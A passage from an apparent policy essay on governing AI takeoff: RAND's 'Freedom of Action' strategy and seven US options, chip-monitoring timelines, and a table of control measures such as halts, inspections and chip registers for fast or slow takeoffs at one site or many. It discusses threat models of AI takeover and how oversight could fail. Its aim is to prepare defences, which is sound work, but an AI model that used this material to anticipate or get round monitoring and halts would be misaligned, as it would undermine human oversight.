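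No such limit is close to becoming law. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, but a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress left the idea out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that some of the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy. A limit on one company would let its rivals catch up, so any limit would need to cover at least the leading developers in the United States and China.

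### RAND's strategy of keeping options open

A government that doesn't know which kind of takeoff to expect could prepare for several. The American research organisation RAND proposed this in a 2026 paper that Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy has four parts:

- Invest in AI safety, in keeping people in control and in sharing the benefits of AI.
- Find out what AI systems and chips exist at home and abroad, and develop ways to verify agreements about them.
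- Reform the national security institutions so that they can use AI and respond to it.
- Help citizens, companies and governments prepare, including with emergency plans.

RAND describes seven strategies the United States might eventually follow. It could try to dominate AI development, develop superintelligence jointly with China and other countries, or coordinate informally while preparing for accidents. It could accelerate development and rely on markets to make AI safe. It could also seek a worldwide halt, or stop its own most advanced work and use force if necessary against foreign projects. If everything else failed, it could build protected settlements where some people might survive.

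The choice depends on five questions that RAND asks: how close dangerous AI is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to restrain development, whether one country or company could gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls could suppress a rival's programme. The question about a decisive lead is close to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson. If a lead can be decisive, acting alone may make sense for the leader, but otherwise nobody will be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world.

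Keeping options open is sensible while these questions are unsettled, but some options take much longer to prepare than others. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring devices for chips are two to five years away. If nobody funds that work now, a verified worldwide halt won't be available when a government decides it wants one. Developers also keep improving their AI while the government waits, so keeping options open can lead to acceleration by default. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks American policy already looks mostly like acceleration, with far too little spent on the equivalent of brakes and seatbelts.

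### Measures for four kinds of takeoff

The table compares takeoffs that last weeks with takeoffs that last years, at one site and at many. It assumes that governments don't know in advance which one they will face.

| Takeoff | Measures that could work | Measures likely to fail | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one site | Inspectors already on site; low limits on chips and training; automatic halts; compulsory waits between generations | New laws; periodic audits; checks before release; sabotage planned after the start | There is one place to watch and switch off, but no time to agree on new powers |
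| Fast, many sites | Halts that reach all of a developer's chips; monitoring inside the company; compulsory waits; a register of chips that already exists | Inspecting or disabling one site; high limits on each cluster; new licences for rented chips | The developer can move much of the work before outsiders find it |
| Slow, one site | Continuous inspection; tests of each generation; limits that tighten after accidents; credible threats of sabotage | A fixed chip limit that nobody lowers | Inspectors can learn and try again, but better algorithms let smaller clusters catch up |
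| Slow, many sites | Audits of whole companies; licences for rented chips; shared reports of accidents; agreed limits on pace; resilience | Promises by one company; rules for the largest sites only | There is time to correct mistakes, but any developer outside the rules can continue |
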